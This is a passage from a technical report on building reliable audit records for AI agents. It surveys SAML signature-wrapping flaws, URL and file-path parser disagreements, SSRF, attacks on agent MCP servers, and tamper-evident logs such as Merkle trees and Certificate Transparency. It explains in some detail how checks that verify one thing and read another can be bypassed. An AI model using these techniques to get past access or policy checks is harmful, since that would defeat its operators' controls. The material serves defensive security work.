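Both comparisons therefore relied on the two parsers finding the same signature in the message, and each researcher produced a document in which they found different ones. The signature check passed because the signature matched a genuine signed block. The digest check passed because the digest matched a forged assertion, but that digest came from a different block, which nobody had signed. The library then logged in the user named in the forged assertion, which had no connection to the signed block.

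An attacker with any one valid signature from an organization's identity provider could log in as anyone there. GitHub found that GitLab, a widely used service for storing source code, was exploitable. It also found that a small change would have made the login secure in this case, even with two parsers. Ruby-saml had already extracted the signed block and checked its signature, so it only needed to take the digest from that same block.

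GitHub Security Lab says the two flaws had basically the same cause. One exploited differences in how the parsers handled document type declarations, which define an XML document's structure, and the other exploited differences in how they handled namespaces. The discovery of the second flaw made the planned repairs for the first useless. The maintainer heard of both in November 2024 and released a fixed version in March 2025. The fix kept both parsers, because removing one would have broken programs that depended on the library.

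In December 2025, PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* showed that version 1.12.4, which included a patch for the earlier flaws, was still open to attack. That version rejected document type declarations and malformed XML, but the parsers could still interpret well-formed XML differently. GitLab's advisory database records this as an incomplete fix for one of the March flaws.

PortSwigger's research also introduced void canonicalization. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), an entry in a catalog kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the canonicalizing routine could return an empty string when given certain invalid input. Ruby-saml then hashed the empty string as if canonicalization had succeeded. The digest of an empty string is always the same, so the check passed regardless of what the assertion contained, and the library then read a forged assertion.

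Two PHP libraries for SAML and signatures had the same fault, while Shibboleth's signing tool and the XMLSec library did not. Version 1.18.0 of ruby-saml, released in March, was not vulnerable either, but people who had installed the smaller patch instead, thinking it made them safe, were still exposed.

### Node-SAML and the flaws of 2026

Node-SAML, a library for JavaScript servers, had a flaw in 2025 that combined two bugs. XML allows processing instructions, which are rarely used notes addressed to a program. When Node-SAML's signature library canonicalized a username containing such a note, it wrongly kept the note's text as part of the name. The parser that later extracted the username dropped the whole note. Users could therefore remove characters from their own usernames without invalidating the signature, because the service verified the full name but read the shortened one. According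 to Trojanowska-Korepta, neither bug was exploitable without the other. The verifying function, like those of 2012, returned only a yes or a no.

Node-SAML 5.1.0 stopped the attack by reading assertions only from the verified content. The canonicalization bug remains, but attackers can no longer exploit it.

More cases followed in 2026, many of them repeating old mistakes in new code. WorkOS's *SAML's rough quarter* (2026), from a company that sells a SAML service, describes two. In February the makers of authentik, an open-source identity provider, fixed a flaw in which the program verified the signed assertion but used whichever assertion came first. In April the monitoring platform OneUptime fixed a nearly identical flaw, in which one library verified the first signature in the document and another took the email address from the first assertion. authentik's *CVE-2026-47201* then reported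 another wrapping flaw in authentik. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18092* (2026) describes a Perl library that searched the whole document for the user's identity instead of only the signed part.

That summer Eric Chiang, technical director of the company Oblique, spent a month using the language model Claude Opus to examine almost every SAML implementation Chiang could find. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Всего месяц работы*, Claude found complete login bypasses in four projects, and ways around the signature check for less important messages, such as logout requests, in twelve. Three of the four bypasses involved signature wrapping, according to Cyber Security News. The other was in authentik again, where a comment in the username had the same kind of effect that Ludwig had described eight years before.

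Chiang concluded that the mature libraries had become much harder to bypass and that new ones keep repeating the old errors. Most of these cases fit that conclusion, but on November 30, CESNET's *Shibboleth Service Provider fixes a critical vulnerability* reported that an outsider could forge a login from any identity provider that a Shibboleth service trusted. The flaw affected every version since 2.0.0 in its default setup. The notice doesn't give the cause, so the program may not have verified one thing and read another, but the flaw is still a reason for some caution about trusting a library because of its age.

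### Which repairs would have worked

Using a single parser would have prevented the ruby-saml flaws of March 2025, but not the comment flaw, which can occur with only one parser, nor would it have stopped authentik from taking the first assertion. Using a single parser also isn't always possible. Somorovsky and colleagues describe companies that check signatures at a security gateway and then forward the message to an application on another machine, whose developers may not know which parser the gateway uses. An agent's payment passes through several companies, so they can't all share a single parser.

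Refusing a message on any error takes less work and would have stopped both void canonicalization and the flaw described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15981* (2026), which concerns a login plugin for WordPress, the website software. The plugin accepted a signature as valid if the function that checked it returned any number other than zero, including the −1 that meant an error had occurred.

Nokogiri doesn't stop when it meets malformed XML. It adds the error to a list that the program has to check, so programmers can miss errors even when they mean to check for them. GitHub found that checking this list would have blocked at least one of the known attacks on ruby-saml, but would not have prevented the disagreement between the parsers. PortSwigger's later attack used a well-formed document. Strict error handling is useful, but it can't detect when two parsers read a well-formed document differently.

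The defense with the best record is to read only the data that was verified. Somorovsky and colleagues called this "only process what is hashed" and proved, in a simple model of the service, that an attacker's chance of success is negligible if the verifying code passes on only the parts it hashed. SimpleSAMLphp did something close to this in 2012. It copied each assertion into a separate document, checked the signature there, and took the username from that copy.

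For services that need the rest of the message too, they proposed that the verifying code pick a random number, attach it to the signed elements, and send the number along with the message. The login code then accepts only elements with that number. If the number has *l* bits, an attacker has to forge a signature or guess the number:

chance of success ≤ max(chance of forging a signature, 2^−*l*)

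With 128 bits, the chance of guessing is about 3 in 10^39. But SAML's format rules for assertions don't allow an extra attribute, so strict software would reject the marked message. Somorovsky and colleagues noted that their simpler remedy was also rare in practice, because it was difficult to implement in many small ways. The cases of 2026 suggest that developers still often leave it out.

The same rule would have prevented most of the other failures. In the 2018 case, a service that read the username from the canonical form would have found the full name, because canonicalization had already removed the comment. With void canonicalization, it would have found an empty string, and the login would have failed. GitHub's point about the digest is the same rule applied one step earlier, to the signed block instead of the assertion.

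However, a program can still match a verified username to the wrong account after checking the signature. On December 2, 2026, *SAML Authentication* (2026) warned that a module for the website software Drupal could look up a user's email address after login in a database that ignores accents. Two different addresses can then match, and one user may get another's account. Drupal rated the flaw critical, though it had no sign of a working attack.

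A service also has to check who signed a document and what kind of document it is. One toolkit in the 2012 study accepted anything the identity provider had signed, including a public description of the provider's settings. An early version of SimpleSAMLphp accepted one of its two signatures from any key.

Some engineers would rather abandon XML signatures. Trail of Bits wants companies to replace SAML with OpenID Connect, a newer login standard based on JSON. SSOReady, which makes login software, advises signing the exact bytes and sending them with the signature, as Latacora does. That's sensible for a new design, but a program could still verify the signed bytes and then take the amount from an unsigned copy beside them, so the rule about verified data still applies.

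### Applying this to audit records

Suppose an audit program receives the bookkeeper's approval of invoice 7781 as a JSON record with the signature inside, and finds that the signature is valid. If it then takes the amount from the original file, it makes the same mistake as the SAML libraries of 2018. A safer program parses the verified bytes again and uses only the result:

```
bytes = canonicalize(record without its signature)
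stop if canonicalization failed or bytes is empty
stop if the signature does not match bytes
approval = parse(bytes)
```

From then on, the program takes the amount and the beneficiary only from `approval`. If the original record had two amounts, an ordinary parser would have kept only one before the program canonicalized the record, and the program verified and will use that one. Another company's program could still read the other amount from the original. Ludwig advised SAML developers to refuse any document that wasn't already in canonical form. This rule would also prevent the mismatch, because a record with two amounts doesn't match the canonicalized bytes, which contain only one. The rule is much easier to impose on new audit records than on existing SAML software, since the designers can require canonical form from the start.

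Audit logs often have two stages too. A log entry may include the digest of an approval stored somewhere else, with a signature that covers only the entry. An auditor checking the stored approval should use the digest from the entry whose signature was just verified. Many systems also copy the digest to a database column for faster searching, and anyone who can write to the database can change that copy. Checking the approval against the copy would repeat ruby-saml's 2025 mistake of using a digest that the verified signature didn't cover.

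An auditor who searches an exported log for invoice 7781 and takes the first match makes the same mistake as the Perl library. If an unsigned entry were placed above the signed one, the auditor would rely on the unsigned entry. The auditor should verify the entries first and search only those that pass.

It also helps to keep the original signed messages, because verification software can turn out to be wrong years later. After the ruby-saml flaws, GitHub knew of no reliable way to tell from the records whether anyone had exploited them, and could only recommend looking for logins from unexpected places. A log line such as "signature valid, user bookkeeper" records the faulty software's conclusion but nothing that would let anyone check it. An auditor who had the messages could run a corrected verifier over every old login. To look for void canonicalization, the auditor would only need to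 search the messages for the digest of an empty string.

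## URLs and file paths that programs read differently

Agents often fetch web pages and change files, so the field that matters in a record is often a URL (a web address) or a file path. text/plain's *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026) warns that programs interpret URLs inconsistently, even though almost all browsers and servers accept them as plain strings. A policy check and the program that makes the request can take the same URL to mean two different servers. The URL in the log then doesn't show which server the agent contacted.

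### Taking a URL apart

Suppose that before paying invoice 7781, the agent downloads it from the vendor:

```
https://billing.example.com:443/invoices/7781?format=pdf
```

| Part | In this URL | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | How to connect |
| Host | billing.example.com | Which server |
| Port | 443 | Which of the server's numbered entry points |
| Path | /invoices/7781 | Which item on the server |
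| Query | format=pdf | Further details of the request |

A URL can also have a username and an @ sign before the host. It can end with a fragment, such as #page=2, which the browser doesn't send to the server.

Two specifications cover URLs. Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter (2005) wrote the IETF's standard, RFC 3986, *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*. WHATWG, a group led by browser makers, continually revises the other, the *URL Standard*. Each row below changes the invoice's URL in one way, and the last two columns show whether each specification counts the result as the same URL.

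| Change | RFC 3986 | WHATWG |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in the host | Same | Same |
| Port 443 left out (the default for https) | Same | Same |
| `/drafts/../invoices/7781` | Same | Same |
| `/%69nvoices/7781` | Same | Different |
| `/Invoices/7781` | Different | Different |
| `/invoices%2F7781` | Different | Different |
| `/invoices/7781/` | Different | Different |

In the third row, the two dots mean "go up one folder", so they cancel out "drafts". The fourth row uses percent-encoding, in which a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits stand for a byte. The code %69 stands for the letter i. RFC 3986 lets a program decode letters, digits and four punctuation marks at any time, because they never separate the parts of a URL. WHATWG's method parses both URLs, writes them out again and compares the results, which leaves %69 in a path unchanged. Two companies can therefore both tidy up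 their URLs correctly before hashing and still get different digests for the same download.

A slash separates the parts of a URL path, so it is not interchangeable with its code, %2F. In /invoices/7781, the second slash separates a folder from an item, while in /invoices%2F7781 the encoded slash is part of a single name. A program that decodes a URL before splitting it can mistake part of a name for a separator. Berners-Lee and colleagues therefore require programs to split a URL into its parts before decoding them, and to decode only once. Security checks on the data should come after decoding.

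Many servers return the same page for a URL with or without a final slash, but a program can't know this without querying the server. RFC 3986 allows comparison rules to miss some equivalent URLs, though as few as practical, but never to treat two different URLs as the same. This is a good priority for an audit trail too, because a false match could hide a download from the wrong place.

### Why two programs can name different hosts

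The two specifications agree about the host in an ordinary URL like the invoice's and differ mainly over malformed URLs. RFC 3986 gives a grammar for valid URLs and mostly leaves the handling of invalid ones to each program. The WHATWG standard is a step-by-step algorithm that repairs many malformed URLs, because browsers have long had to handle badly written links. For web addresses, it accepts missing or extra slashes after the scheme, decodes percent-encoding in the host and treats a backslash as a slash. It classes such faults as validation errors, which don't necessarily stop the parser.

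A backslash can cause two programs to read different hosts from the same URL. Under RFC 3986, the part of the URL that contains the host ends at the next slash, question mark or number sign. Under the WHATWG standard, a backslash ends it too, so a browser may stop there while another program reads on. The other program should reject the URL, since RFC 3986 doesn't allow backslashes, but many parsers don't enforce this.

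Programs also read numeric addresses differently. Under RFC 3986, an IPv4 address must be written as four decimal numbers separated by dots, but many operating systems and the WHATWG parser accept other forms. A filter that looks for forbidden addresses as text will miss some of them, so RFC 3986 advises converting each address to a number before checking it.

Most browsers follow the WHATWG URL standard, while many libraries and command-line tools follow RFC 3986, according to *yoU aRe a Liar*, by Ajmani, Koishybayev and Kapravelos. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of parsers for another format, says that URL parsers often try to follow both specifications, or follow RFCs that the IETF has replaced. If an agent browses with Chrome behind a policy check written in Python, the browser could easily follow WHATWG while the check follows RFC 3986.

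### What the parser studies found

Most of this research concerns server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly, often to a machine inside a company's network. Developers usually defend against it by checking the URL's host against a list of permitted or forbidden hosts. The attacker then looks for a URL that the code doing the check and the code sending the request will parse differently.

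In a 2017 conference talk, *A New Era of SSRF*, the security researcher Orange Tsai reported at least two kinds of weakness in each of ten libraries and tools that make web requests. Tsai also compared eight URL parsers with curl, a widely used program for fetching URLs. For one malformed URL, five of the parsers returned a different host from the one curl contacted. The curl developers released a patch, but Tsai found a way around it. The developers declined to fix the bypass, saying that curl's documentation instructs programmers to supply correct URLs.

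Tsai found three ways past the protections in WordPress, which ran 27% of the web at the time, according to Black Hat's *A New Era of SSRF* (2017). Tsai demonstrated them on MyBB, a web forum program, because WordPress had not yet fixed its flaws. MyBB used one function to extract the host, a second to look up its address, and curl to make the request, and any two of these could handle the same URL differently.

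Security teams at Claroty and Snyk examined URL parsers by hand in 2022. Claroty's *Exploiting URL Parsing Confusion* counts 16 libraries and tools and five categories of disagreement among them: missing or malformed schemes, irregular numbers of slashes, backslashes, percent-encoding, and the use of a general parser on a URL whose scheme needs its own parser. Snyk's *URL confusion vulnerabilities in the wild* (2022) counts 15 and leaves out the last category. The teams found eight vulnerabilities in other software. Several of them let a link to a trusted site redirect the user to an attacker's site.

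Claroty's main example is Log4j, a Java library that programs use to write their logs. A flaw disclosed in December 2021 let an attacker make a server run hostile code by getting Log4j to record a certain kind of string. An early fix allowed the library to load code only from permitted hosts, by default only the machine itself. But Log4j used one parser to check the URL's host and another when fetching the code. For a malformed URL, the first parser returned the permitted host, while on some systems the second returned a different one, which Log4j then contacted. A log of the check would have shown a permitted request to the local machine.

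Ajmani and colleagues automated the comparison by taking 1,445 URLs from the test suites of eight parsers and running them through the other parsers. They found 4,262 inconsistencies. About 56% of these affected the scheme, host or port, which browsers use to decide whether two pages belong to the same site. They sorted the causes into seven categories, which overlap heavily with Claroty's but add control characters and the handling of double dots in paths.

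As with the JSON studies, the total overstates the danger in everyday use. It also includes cases where a parser rejected the input, which is usually the safer outcome. Ajmani and colleagues also object that neither specification describes an exact implementation. That seems unfair to WHATWG's specification, which is largely an algorithm. Their evidence supports the narrower complaint that a precise algorithm doesn't help much when half the programs follow something else.

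Disagreement also affects software built to inspect URLs. *WYSISNWIV*, a 2015 study by Yang, Damopoulos and Portokalidis, found that the same URL could lead a browser to one page and a security scanner to another. *PickleFuzzer* describes a later study that tested fifteen parsers, grouped their differences into seven pitfalls and used these to get past URL scanners. An auditor who pastes a logged URL into a browser to see what the agent saw could be misled in the same way.

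### File paths and agent tools

File paths have fewer parts than URLs, but a program can still check one thing and open another. Suppose an agent may read only files in the folder /work/invoices. A check that the path begins with that text would also admit /work/invoices-old. WHATWG warns about this mistake for URL paths and instead compares whole segments, the pieces between slashes.

Comparing segments doesn't help with symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder somewhere else. If /work/invoices/latest links to the payroll folder, every path through it looks permitted, but the operating system follows the link and opens a payroll file. The check has to find the real path before it compares segments.

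*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an audit of an MCP server that had this flaw. The server's own developers tested how it would withstand hostile requests over the network. The server resolved double dots but compared only the text of the path, without consulting the file system. It now resolves the deepest existing folder in the path and checks whether the result is inside the permitted area. It can't always resolve the full path, because an agent may be asking to create a new file.

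The audit also found that the filter meant to keep the server from contacting internal addresses did not recognize one standard way of writing them. Access tokens worked correctly in both cases, so a log could have shown a properly authenticated user making a permitted request.

It is less clear how common such flaws are in agent tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, cites an industry analysis in which up to 30% of tested servers were open to request forgery, though "up to" gives only an upper limit. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which analyzed 39,884 repositories of MCP server code, found that resolving links and relative parts before checking a path was one of the three main defenses. According to the paper, the check works only if it comes after every change to the path. If a program decodes a path again after checking it, the path it uses may differ from the one it checked.

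URL and path errors can also combine. Canva's *When URL parsers disagree (CVE-2023-38633)* describes a flaw in the image library librsvg, where two parsers interpreted URLs for local files differently, which allowed access to files outside the permitted folder.

### The destination requested and the destination reached

Even if every program reads a URL the same way, the URL shows only what the agent requested. A server can answer with a redirect, which tells the client to fetch another URL. Many clients follow redirects automatically, so an agent that requests an invoice from billing.example.com may receive a file from a different company's server. If the operator's software logs only the first URL, the log will omit the second company's server. The policy check also needs to examine each new URL, or a permitted host could redirect the agent to a forbidden one.

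The address behind a host name can also change. Before connecting, the client asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the name's numeric address, and whoever controls the name can change the answer at any time. In one of Tsai's attacks on MyBB, MyBB looked up the name and approved the address, then curl looked up the name again and received a different address, although both programs had read the URL correctly. MCP-38 lists the same problem among the threats to MCP systems.

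Symbolic links have the same weakness, because someone can change where a link points between the check and when the file is opened, or after the agent has finished. An auditor who follows the link a month later may find a file that the agent never touched.

The content behind a URL can change as well. Berners-Lee and colleagues describe URLs as "late-binding", which means that the result depends on when a program uses them. The vendor could replace the invoice at the same address after the agent has read it. A useful record of the download would therefore have several lines, for example:

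```
requested:   https://billing.example.com/invoices/7781?format=pdf
parsed:      https | billing.example.com | 443 | /invoices/7781 | format=pdf
connected:   192.0.2.10
redirected:  https://files.example.net/7781.pdf
parsed:      https | files.example.net | 443 | /7781.pdf
connected:   198.51.100.7
received:    SHA-256 digest of the file
```

The program that makes the request should supply the parsed lines, since separate logging software might parse the URL differently. For a file, the equivalent record would contain the path the agent asked for, the real path the program opened, and a digest of the contents.

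The closest published guidance is about making requests, not logging them. Snyk recommends using as few parsers as possible, parsing each URL once where it enters the system, and passing on the parsed result. Tsai advises programmers to connect using only the host and address they have checked and never to reuse the original URL. A system that follows this advice would already have most of what the log needs. The curl project has offered its URL parser to other programs since 2018. In *Don't mix URL parsers* (2022), Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, recommends that applications that fetch with curl also use its parser to examine URLs.

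For agents that handle payments, operators could go further and refuse any URL that causes a validation error. This would block some harmless links, such as those with a space in the path, but it would remove many of the inputs on which parsers disagree. It wouldn't help with redirects or DNS, because every URL involved may be well formed. Tsai's other recommendation, a firewall that blocks traffic to internal machines, helps in those cases because it acts on the actual connection.

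Many websites can share one IP address, so the log needs the host name as well as the address. If the agent's traffic passes through a proxy (a server that makes requests on its behalf), the client may see only the proxy's address, and the real destination will be in the proxy's records.

Logging URLs in detail can also expose secrets. RFC 3986 advises against putting passwords in URLs, partly because browsers and proxies routinely log URLs, and some services put access keys in the query string. An operator should remove these secrets before storing the URL and mark where they were, since removing them changes the URL's digest.

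## Logs that reveal tampering, from hash chains to transparency logs

Anyone who can remove a password from a log can also change an amount in it. A tamper-evident log lets someone else detect such a change if they kept the right digest beforehand, but it doesn't prevent the change.

### A chain of three entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry's digest depends on the digest of the entry before it:

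```
digest of entry n = SHA-256(digest of entry n-1, text of entry n)
```

Suppose the bookkeeper approves 4,000 dollars for invoice 7781, but the agent pays 40,000 by mistake. The operator's log might look like this, with invented digests cut to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01 approval, invoice 7781, 4,000 USD | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | 14:02 payment, invoice 7781, 40,000 USD | 5c1e | a93f |
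| 3 | 14:05 email to vendor, "payment sent" | a93f | 07d2 |

Someone changes 40,000 to 4,000 in entry 2 to hide the mistake. An auditor who recomputes the chain now gets e6b8 for that entry, which doesn't match the stored a93f. If the culprit also replaces the stored digest with e6b8, entry 3 still has a93f as its previous digest, so the auditor finds the mismatch there.

But the culprit can correct the remaining digests too. Putting e6b8 into entry 3 changes that entry's digest to 4b70, and once the culprit has stored 4b70, every digest in the log is correct again. A longer log takes more work, but a computer can redo a million short entries in about a second. The log's operator can always recompute the digests. A hash chain alone therefore catches only people who can't do this or don't bother.

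The culprit can't make the chain end in 07d2 again, because nobody knows how to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. If the bank received 07d2 that evening, it can tell that a log ending in 4b70 is not the log that existed then. A final digest used in this way is called a checkpoint. It is normally signed, together with the number of entries, so that the operator can't disown it later.

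A checkpoint protects only the entries that were in the log when the operator issued it. If the bank collects one at midnight each day, the operator can still rewrite the afternoon's entries before midnight.

### Who might cheat

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) introduced the linked chain as a way to prove when a document existed, for example in a dispute over an invention. The client sends a time-stamping service only the document's digest, so the service never sees the document. The service returns a signed certificate that contains a serial number, the time, the client's ID, the digest, and data from the previous certificate. When the next request arrives, the service also tells the earlier client who made it.

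A challenger who suspects the service of backdating a document can ask the next client for their certificate, then the client after that, and so on. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only way to cheat was to fabricate a chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

A published checkpoint ends the search sooner. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed combining many digests into one and printing it in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. A forger would have to alter the copies in every library. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current digest in the *New York Times*.

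Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked on a different danger, an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. Their machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and destroys the old one:

```
next key = hash("Increment Hash", current key)
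```

Hashing can't be reversed, so an intruder who steals today's key can't work out yesterday's key or forge yesterday's entries. The trusted computer has the first key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion when it next receives the log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that this scheme can't protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. They also noted that a machine with a constant, reliable connection could send each entry to the trusted computer as it was written. Most agents run on servers with such a connection, so their operators have little excuse for keeping the only copy of the log.

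That design relies on the machine being honest until someone breaks into it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed instead that the logger may be dishonest from the start. That assumption is better when a company logs its own agent's actions and may later be blamed for them.

Crosby and Wallach defined tamper evidence in terms of auditing, because tampering goes undetected unless someone examines the log. In their scheme, an auditor can make the logger prove that a particular entry is in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's. A hash chain can support both proofs, but only if the auditor goes through every entry in between. For a randomly chosen entry among 80 million, they estimated that this might take 800 megabytes. Their prototype, which used a tree of digests, needed 3 kilobytes. It logged 1,750 events a second on one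 processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures.

### Merkle trees

The tree is a version of the Merkle tree, in which each digest covers the two digests below it and the one at the top, the root, covers everything. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), give one formula for a leaf, which covers a log entry, and another for the nodes above:

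```
leaf = HASH(0x00 || entry)
node = HASH(0x01 || left digest || right digest)
```

The two bars mean "followed by", and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. Without those bytes, someone could join two digests from the middle of the tree, present the result as a log entry, and get a valid proof for an entry nobody wrote.

With eight entries, the tree has three levels above the leaves:

```
                        root
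               /                    \
           h1234                    h5678
          /     \                  /     \
       h12       h34            h56       h78
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose the bank holds the root and the payment for invoice 7781 is entry 3. To prove that the entry is in the log, the operator sends the entry and three digests: h4, h12 and h5678. This is an inclusion proof. The bank computes the rest:

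```
h3    = HASH(0x00 || entry 3)
h34   = HASH(0x01 || h3 || h4)
h1234 = HASH(0x01 || h12 || h34)
root  = HASH(0x01 || h1234 || h5678)
```

If the result equals the root the bank already holds, entry 3 was in the log when the operator issued that checkpoint. The bank learns nothing about the other seven entries, which may concern other customers.

Doubling the number of entries adds one digest to the proof. A million is slightly less than 2^20, so a proof in a log with a million entries needs at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

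A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the bank has a checkpoint from when the log had six entries. When a tree isn't full, RFC 9162 puts the largest possible power of two on the left, so the old root covered h1234 and h56. The operator now sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the bank uses them to compute both roots:

```
old root = HASH(0x01 || h1234 || h56)
new root = HASH(0x01 || h1234 || HASH(0x01 || h56 || h78))
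```

If the operator had changed entry 2 in the meantime, h1234 would be different. Neither its old value nor its new one would produce both correct roots, so no set of digests would satisfy both equations. For a log that has grown to a million entries, the proof has at most 21 digests.

### Different logs for different readers

An operator can pass all of these checks by keeping two logs. It can show the bank a log in which the agent paid 40,000 dollars, and show the bookkeeper's employer one in which the agent paid 4,000. Each log has its own tree and signed checkpoints, and every proof within it is valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't catch this, so they tell readers to treat each log as a trusted third party.

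The bank and the employer can catch it by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints are for eight entries but the roots differ, the operator has signed two contradictory statements, and anyone can verify the signatures. If one log is longer than the other, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce.

Someone still has to make the comparison. Crosby and Wallach wanted clients to pass every new checkpoint to auditors immediately, so that a client couldn't later help the logger undo it. They also assumed that at least one auditor was incorruptible. In practice, a bank and its customers' employers have no routine for exchanging digests.

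A witness does this job for them. It is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log. When a new one arrives, the witness asks for a consistency proof, and if the proof is valid, it adds its own signature. Readers then accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed. If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *q* signatures, then for two contradictory checkpoints to pass,

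witnesses that signed both ≥ 2*q* − *n*

If four of five witnesses must sign, at least three would have to cheat together. Witnesses don't need to see the entries, so a competitor or regulator could serve as one without learning whom the company pays.

In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed an alternative to the chain in which the document's digest determines which *k* users must sign the time stamp, so the client can't choose accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of users are dishonest, the client would have to try about (1/*ε*)^*k* digests before finding one that selects only dishonest users. If a tenth of users are dishonest and ten must sign, that is about ten billion attempts.

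### Certificate Transparency

The best-known transparency log system, Certificate Transparency, records website certificates. A certificate links a website to its public key, and browsers accept it because a certificate authority signed it. An authority that issues a certificate to the wrong person lets that person impersonate the site. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that don't come with enough signed timestamps from trusted logs.

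In the original 2013 design, the log signs the timestamp immediately as a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports that several important logs missed this deadline, which can lead browsers to stop trusting a log. If an agent's payments were logged this way, the operator could hold a receipt for a day before the entry was in any log.

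The old logs also became expensive to run as the number of certificates grew. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, now issues more in a day than existed in all of 2013. Its logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run, and one test log failed when its database reached a limit of 16 terabytes. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it. When operators limited download speeds in response, they slowed the monitoring that the logs exist for.

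Its replacement logs follow a design Filippo Valsorda suggested in 2023. They publish the tree as ordinary files of 256 items each, which any web server or cache can deliver cheaply. They also add a certificate to the tree before returning the timestamp, which Aas concedes makes submission slightly slower.

RFC 9162 was meant to replace the 2013 protocol, but it is only experimental, and logs have moved to Valsorda's design instead. In November 2025, DeBlasio (2025), writing for the Chrome team in *Discussion*, said the team was increasingly comfortable dropping its requirement for one log of the old type. The next month, McPherrin (2025) reported in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* that many certificate authorities were already using the new logs. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only the new type as operating.

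### A mismatch between two forms of one certificate

A certificate has to contain its timestamps, but the logs can't sign timestamps for a certificate that doesn't exist yet. The authority therefore first creates a precertificate, with the same content plus a marker that stops browsers from accepting it. The logs sign timestamps for the precertificate, and the authority puts these into the final certificate. The extension fields of the precertificate and the final certificate must be identical byte for byte, apart from the marker and the timestamps. To verify a timestamp, a browser removes the timestamps from the certificate and checks the signature against the rest, much as a recipient of signed JSON removes the signature field before checking the signature.

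On June 15, 2023, Let's Encrypt issued 645 certificates that didn't match their precertificates. Andrew Ayer, whose company monitors the logs, describes the incident in agwa.name's *The Story Behind Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime* (2023). His software began sending hundreds of alerts at 15:41 UTC, about five minutes after the first mismatch, because the timestamps' signatures weren't valid for the certificates that contained them. Chrome and Safari rejected the certificates for the same reason.

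Let's Encrypt's engineers explained the cause in the public bug report that Ayer had opened, *Let's Encrypt* (agwa-bugs, 2023). They had restarted their servers one at a time to remove an optional policy reference from all new certificates. For about a minute in each data center, one server could create a precertificate with the old settings and another could create the final certificate with the new settings, or vice versa. There was no attack, and each document was well formed.

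The servers built each certificate from scratch because other authorities had introduced errors by editing existing ones. The authority Sectigo instead derives the final certificate from the precertificate, which would have prevented the mismatch. Let's Encrypt ran extensive automatic checks, but these examined one document at a time. The same change had produced seven mismatches in its test environment a month earlier, and nobody noticed. Let's Encrypt has since added a check that compares the two forms before signing.

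The quick discovery depended on the logs containing both forms. Only precertificates are certain to be logged, but Let's Encrypt also submits its final certificates. If an agent's operator logged the approved payment but not the request actually sent, a monitor would have nothing to compare it with.

Browser makers and other overseers also treat a precertificate as proof that a matching certificate exists. Otherwise an authority caught with a bad precertificate could claim that it never issued the certificate, and Ayer writes that some have tried. Let's Encrypt therefore had to revoke all 645 certificates as if it had issued two different ones under each serial number. An agent's operator who logs a payment just before sending it should likewise have to account for the payment as made, unless the bank's record shows that it failed.

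### Rekor and SCITT

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public transparency log called Rekor. When a developer signs a program, Sigstore's tools record the signature and the program's digest in Rekor. Users can check that the signature is in the log, and developers can search the log for signatures made in their name that they don't recognize. Rekor's second version, released in 2025, also stores its tree as static files.

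Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is an IETF architecture for transparency logs that accept signed statements about almost anything. The issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. If the statement meets the service's rules, the service registers it and returns a receipt, which the issuer can attach to the statement so that others can verify the registration without contacting the service. Unlike the old certificate timestamps, the receipt proves that the statement is already in the log.

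SCITT began with software supply chains, but Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) apply it to agents in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. The May 2026 version of their draft cites SCITT as an Internet-Draft. In their plan, an auditing service separate from the agent puts each record into canonical form, signs it and registers it before it leaves the environment where the agent runs. They also suggest attaching evidence of what software was running at the time, since a receipt doesn't cover that.

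Kuehlewind and Birkholz write that once the log has issued a receipt, nobody can deny the record's existence or show an auditor an inconsistent history. The receipt is enough to establish that the record exists, but ruling out an inconsistent history requires witnesses or some other comparison of checkpoints, because a dishonest service could issue valid receipts from two different logs.

### Two logs built for agents

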